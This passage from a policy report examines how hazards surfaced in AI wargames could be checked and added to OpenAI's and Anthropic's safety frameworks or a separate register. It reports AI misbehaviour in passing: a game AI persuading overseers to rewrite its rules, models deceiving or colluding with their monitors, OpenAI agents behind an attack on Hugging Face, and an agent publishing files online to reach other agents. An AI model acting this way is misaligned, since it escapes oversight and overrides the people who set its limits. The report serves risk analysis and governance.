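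After the raters have decided that a hazard is new, someone has to find out whether it is real. A good first step is to break it into claims that different people can check. The burglary is a danger only if the testing office would hold complete copies of the models, its security would be worse than the companies', and thieves could copy a model without anyone noticing. It makes sense to start with the claim that is easiest to disprove. For example, one telephone call to officials might show that they would test the models on the companies' own computers, which would leave nothing at the office to steal.

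The right test depends on the kind of hazard. If the hazard lies in a model's behaviour, researchers can experiment on models. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, an AI persuaded people to rewrite its rules. To test whether a real model could do this, researchers could have it advise one group of volunteers on changing its instructions, give another group neutral advice, and compare the two groups' choices. A failure to persuade anyone would be evidence only about that model in that experiment. If the hazard depends on how officials would react, the organisers could ask those officials or run more games that vary only the suspected cause.

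Judging how serious a hazard is also takes more than one person. The two military contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of their 35 shared hazards, but on two they differed by three grades, one choosing "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of their disagreements came from differences between their designs, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials. Asking two people to rate a hazard separately and then explain any difference can therefore reveal what the danger depends on.

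Confirming one hazard may change how others are assessed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that when open-ended red-teaming (experts trying to make a model misbehave) uncovers a new risk or pathway, developers model the other kinds of risk it affects. The same could apply to games. If the testing office turned out to be easy to rob, the government would also have to consider what else was stored there, such as test results showing which models can help someone make a biological weapon.

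Each candidate hazard needs a named person to investigate it and a date for reporting back. The organisers should publish the results for every candidate, including those that were not confirmed, so that others can work out how often the games identify a real hazard. They should also keep the original notes, including the ideas that raters rejected as impossible, because a later model may make one of them possible. Pauly could study the nuclear games decades later only because archives had kept the teams' papers.

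Publishing a real weakness straight away could help a thief, so the organisers can warn the testing office privately and publish only the fingerprint of their description. Once the office has better locks, they can release the description, and anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint from the day of the game.

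## Can a hazard found in a game enter a developer's safety framework?

Someone still has to act on a hazard that passes all these checks. The obvious place for an AI hazard is a developer's safety framework, the published policy on which severe risks the company tracks and what it does at set thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes these policies as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

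A game's finding about how a model behaves could enter a developer's safety framework fairly easily. But many of the best-known findings from AI games are about what governments and companies do to one another, and those rarely fit the rules developers use to decide which risks to include.

### How a risk gets onto the list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each one, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, and requires safeguards when a model crosses one. It tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

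- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path, enabled by advanced AI, that leads to severe harm.
- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
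- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Risks that don't meet these criteria can become Research Categories, which OpenAI studies in the hope of measuring them later. The "undermining safeguards" category covers models that deceive people or collude with the AI systems that oversee them. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, an AI obeyed its rules but persuaded the people in charge to rewrite them, which would also fit this category. Researchers can test a model for that behaviour, so OpenAI could add it without changing its criteria.

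Someone would first have to bring the hazard to the company's attention. OpenAI says its risk assessment draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. A group of company leaders reviews proposed changes to its safety framework, and the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decision. The framework has no procedure for outsiders to submit a hazard, so the organisers of a game would probably need a contact inside the company.

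Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself. The main text gives no general criteria for adding a risk, but Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining how it chose which threats to assess.

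### Exercises and accidents

Neither the *Preparedness Framework* nor the main text of Anthropic's policy mentions wargames or tabletop exercises. The same is true of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations in California and under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI refers to "structured processes" for identifying risks and developing scenarios, but doesn't say whether anyone plays the scenarios out.

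AI companies hosted four of the 43 Intelligence Rising games. None of these three documents connects a risk category to those games or any others. The games may still have had some influence, since an employee who had played one could have raised an idea from it in a meeting without anyone recording its source.

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, had a more obvious place for hazards found in games. It included a workstream for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The 2025 version has no such workstream, though OpenAI still promises to review its categories periodically and when it learns something significant. In 2025 OpenAI also gave safety drills a lower priority, preferring to red-team its safeguards continuously. Red-teaming can show that a safeguard fails, but it won't necessarily show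 whether the people who notice the failure know whom to tell. Not knowing whom to tell was part of what went wrong before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

The attack changed OpenAI's policies faster than any game is known to have done. Four weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. OpenAI was still using that framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that a model had reached the highest cyber threshold for the first time. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to document the safety of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs before continuing them, and OpenAI was working on a framework to make this a formal practice.

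Accidents can also influence the rules through an official process. When OpenAI reviews its governance framework each year, the things it lists for consideration include incidents elsewhere in the industry. The list gives only examples, so a finding from an exercise could count too, but somebody would have to argue for it.

OpenAI has since looked for other ways to find what it missed. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models trying to reach the internet, break out of their test environments, or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. This resembles a game with a live opponent, but all three goals come from what happened in July. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company has also given four outside organisations access to its models, code and staff, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated".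 They might well find some, but their assignments concern OpenAI's models and safeguards, so they are unlikely to discover how a foreign government would react to either.

### Four findings and five criteria

Four findings from the games show which kinds of hazard meet OpenAI's criteria and which do not. OpenAI has not published a decision on any of them, and some of the entries below are debatable.

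| Finding | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Yes | No | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes, if the thief uses its new abilities | Yes |
| A rival attacks the leading developer | Arguably | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Officials respond to the wrong attacker | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, once they use force |
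| Companies neglect safety late in a race | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if advanced AI causes the harm | Eventually |

All four hazards fail OpenAI's measurability criterion, which requires a test of what a model can do. These hazards depend on what people do, so the same model could be safe in one political situation and lead to war in another.

The frameworks treat **theft of weights** as a reason for safeguards rather than as a risk category. The developer holds the weights and can protect them. OpenAI requires stronger security for its more capable models, including regularly updated descriptions of how an attacker might reach them. Anthropic addresses theft at three of its four thresholds, and for its most capable models it recommends protection against attackers with a government's resources. A new route to theft is therefore probably the easiest kind of game finding to fit into a framework.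 If a player thought of robbing a government testing office, a company's security staff could add that office to their list of places to protect without needing approval for a new risk category.

A rival's attack on the leading AI developer has no clear place in these frameworks. Governments could already bomb each other's computing centres in 2021, so the outcome isn't net new, even though the motive is. Advanced AI also provokes this attack rather than enabling it, which makes it an awkward fit for OpenAI's definition of plausibility. Anthropic comes closer, because its threshold for automated research refers to international security and rapid disruptions to the global balance of power. But the safeguards it recommends at that threshold address misuse, stolen weights, malicious insiders and AI with dangerous goals. A company could adopt all of them without giving a frightened government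 any less reason to attack, since in Intelligence Rising a safe system in a rival's hands could be just as threatening as an unsafe one.

**Responding to the wrong attacker** is mostly a mistake that officials would make, as when RAND's players worried about blaming China for something a rogue AI had done. A developer can't set up the private channel to Beijing that those players wanted, but it can make sure it recognises its own agents quickly. That part of the finding belongs in OpenAI's incident response plan, which covers identifying the cause and reporting to the authorities. In July, OpenAI's staff needed nine days to identify the company's agents. The company could test the plan by staging an attack with harmless agents and timing how long staff take to identify them.

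Neglecting safety late in a race is a hard hazard for a company to cover in its own framework, because the hazard is that the company stops following the framework. Both developers' frameworks address competition. OpenAI's allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

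Anthropic describes the race as a collective action problem, in which a developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones set the pace. It promises to delay if it is building a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also has commitments that apply when it can be confident that other developers are meeting the same standards. Neither covers what Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in Intelligence Rising, where teams often reached the final technology together and had trouble trusting one another. Anthropic says that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this does not commit it to pausing.

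This finding suggests asking both companies what they would do in a close race against a rival they don't trust. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its commitments if others didn't make similar ones. A game can't show whether Anthropic would do so, but the company's executives could play through that situation and compare their decisions with the policy.

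### The case for keeping frameworks narrow

Adding a category to a safety framework can restrict a developer's work. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model that crosses the lower of two thresholds can't go on sale without adequate safeguards. If it crosses the higher one, development has to stop until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be enough. A company needs a test for when to apply such rules. If "a rival might attack us" were a category, staff would have to decide what level of alarm abroad should halt a training run, and a competitor's government could stop the company's work by making threats.

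Companies also have much more control over their own models than over international relations. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on its main measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. A longer list of promises would take staff away from those measures and include some promises the company couldn't keep. Breaking those might make its other promises less believable.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows the weakness of this position. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework*, arguing that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions and that the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi replied that even if a risk needs a response from society, the developer isn't "off the hook". The same is true of a race between countries. A developer can't end the race, but it decides when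 to announce a breakthrough, how much to reveal about it and whether to warn its government first.

About a year later, a similar risk appeared in the *Frontier Governance Framework* under the name "harmful manipulation", presumably because of the new legal requirements. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. So a company can list a risk it can't yet measure if a regulator gives it a reason to. The governance framework also sets a much lower severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

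### The case for a separate register

Hazards that arise between countries or companies could go into a separate register, which wouldn't trigger any automatic limits on a model. Each entry would describe the chain of events, where the idea came from, what evidence supports it, who could prevent it, and what would show that it was becoming more likely. For an attack by a rival state, a warning sign might be a government declaring that it won't accept another country's lead in AI. Diplomats would be responsible for preventing it, since the Intelligence Rising facilitators recommend an agreement between states as the precaution.

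A government or an independent body would probably have to keep the register, because no single company can deal with most of the entries and each has reasons to leave some out. Companies already treat part of this problem as public policy. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for AI companies to act together on the pace of development, and for governments to change the companies' incentives and help them coordinate.

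OpenAI's rules for disclosing incidents, introduced in September 2026, offer a partial model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company published six previously unknown cases with the rules, including one in which an agent put files on the public internet to share them with other agents. The rules cover incidents that have already happened. A register of foreseen hazards would need stricter entry checks, because people can imagine many more disasters than actually happen.

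The main danger is that nobody would act on the register's entries. Without thresholds or deadlines, companies and governments could use it to shelve awkward ideas. Some entries would also be diplomatically sensitive, and others might help an attacker, so part of the register would have to stay private.

Anthropic's Risk Reports could give the register some influence. The company already has to state its criteria for choosing which threats to assess. It could also list the register entries it considered and explain in a sentence why it left out any of them. If it wrote that an attack by a rival was a matter for the government, readers could ask the government who was working on it.
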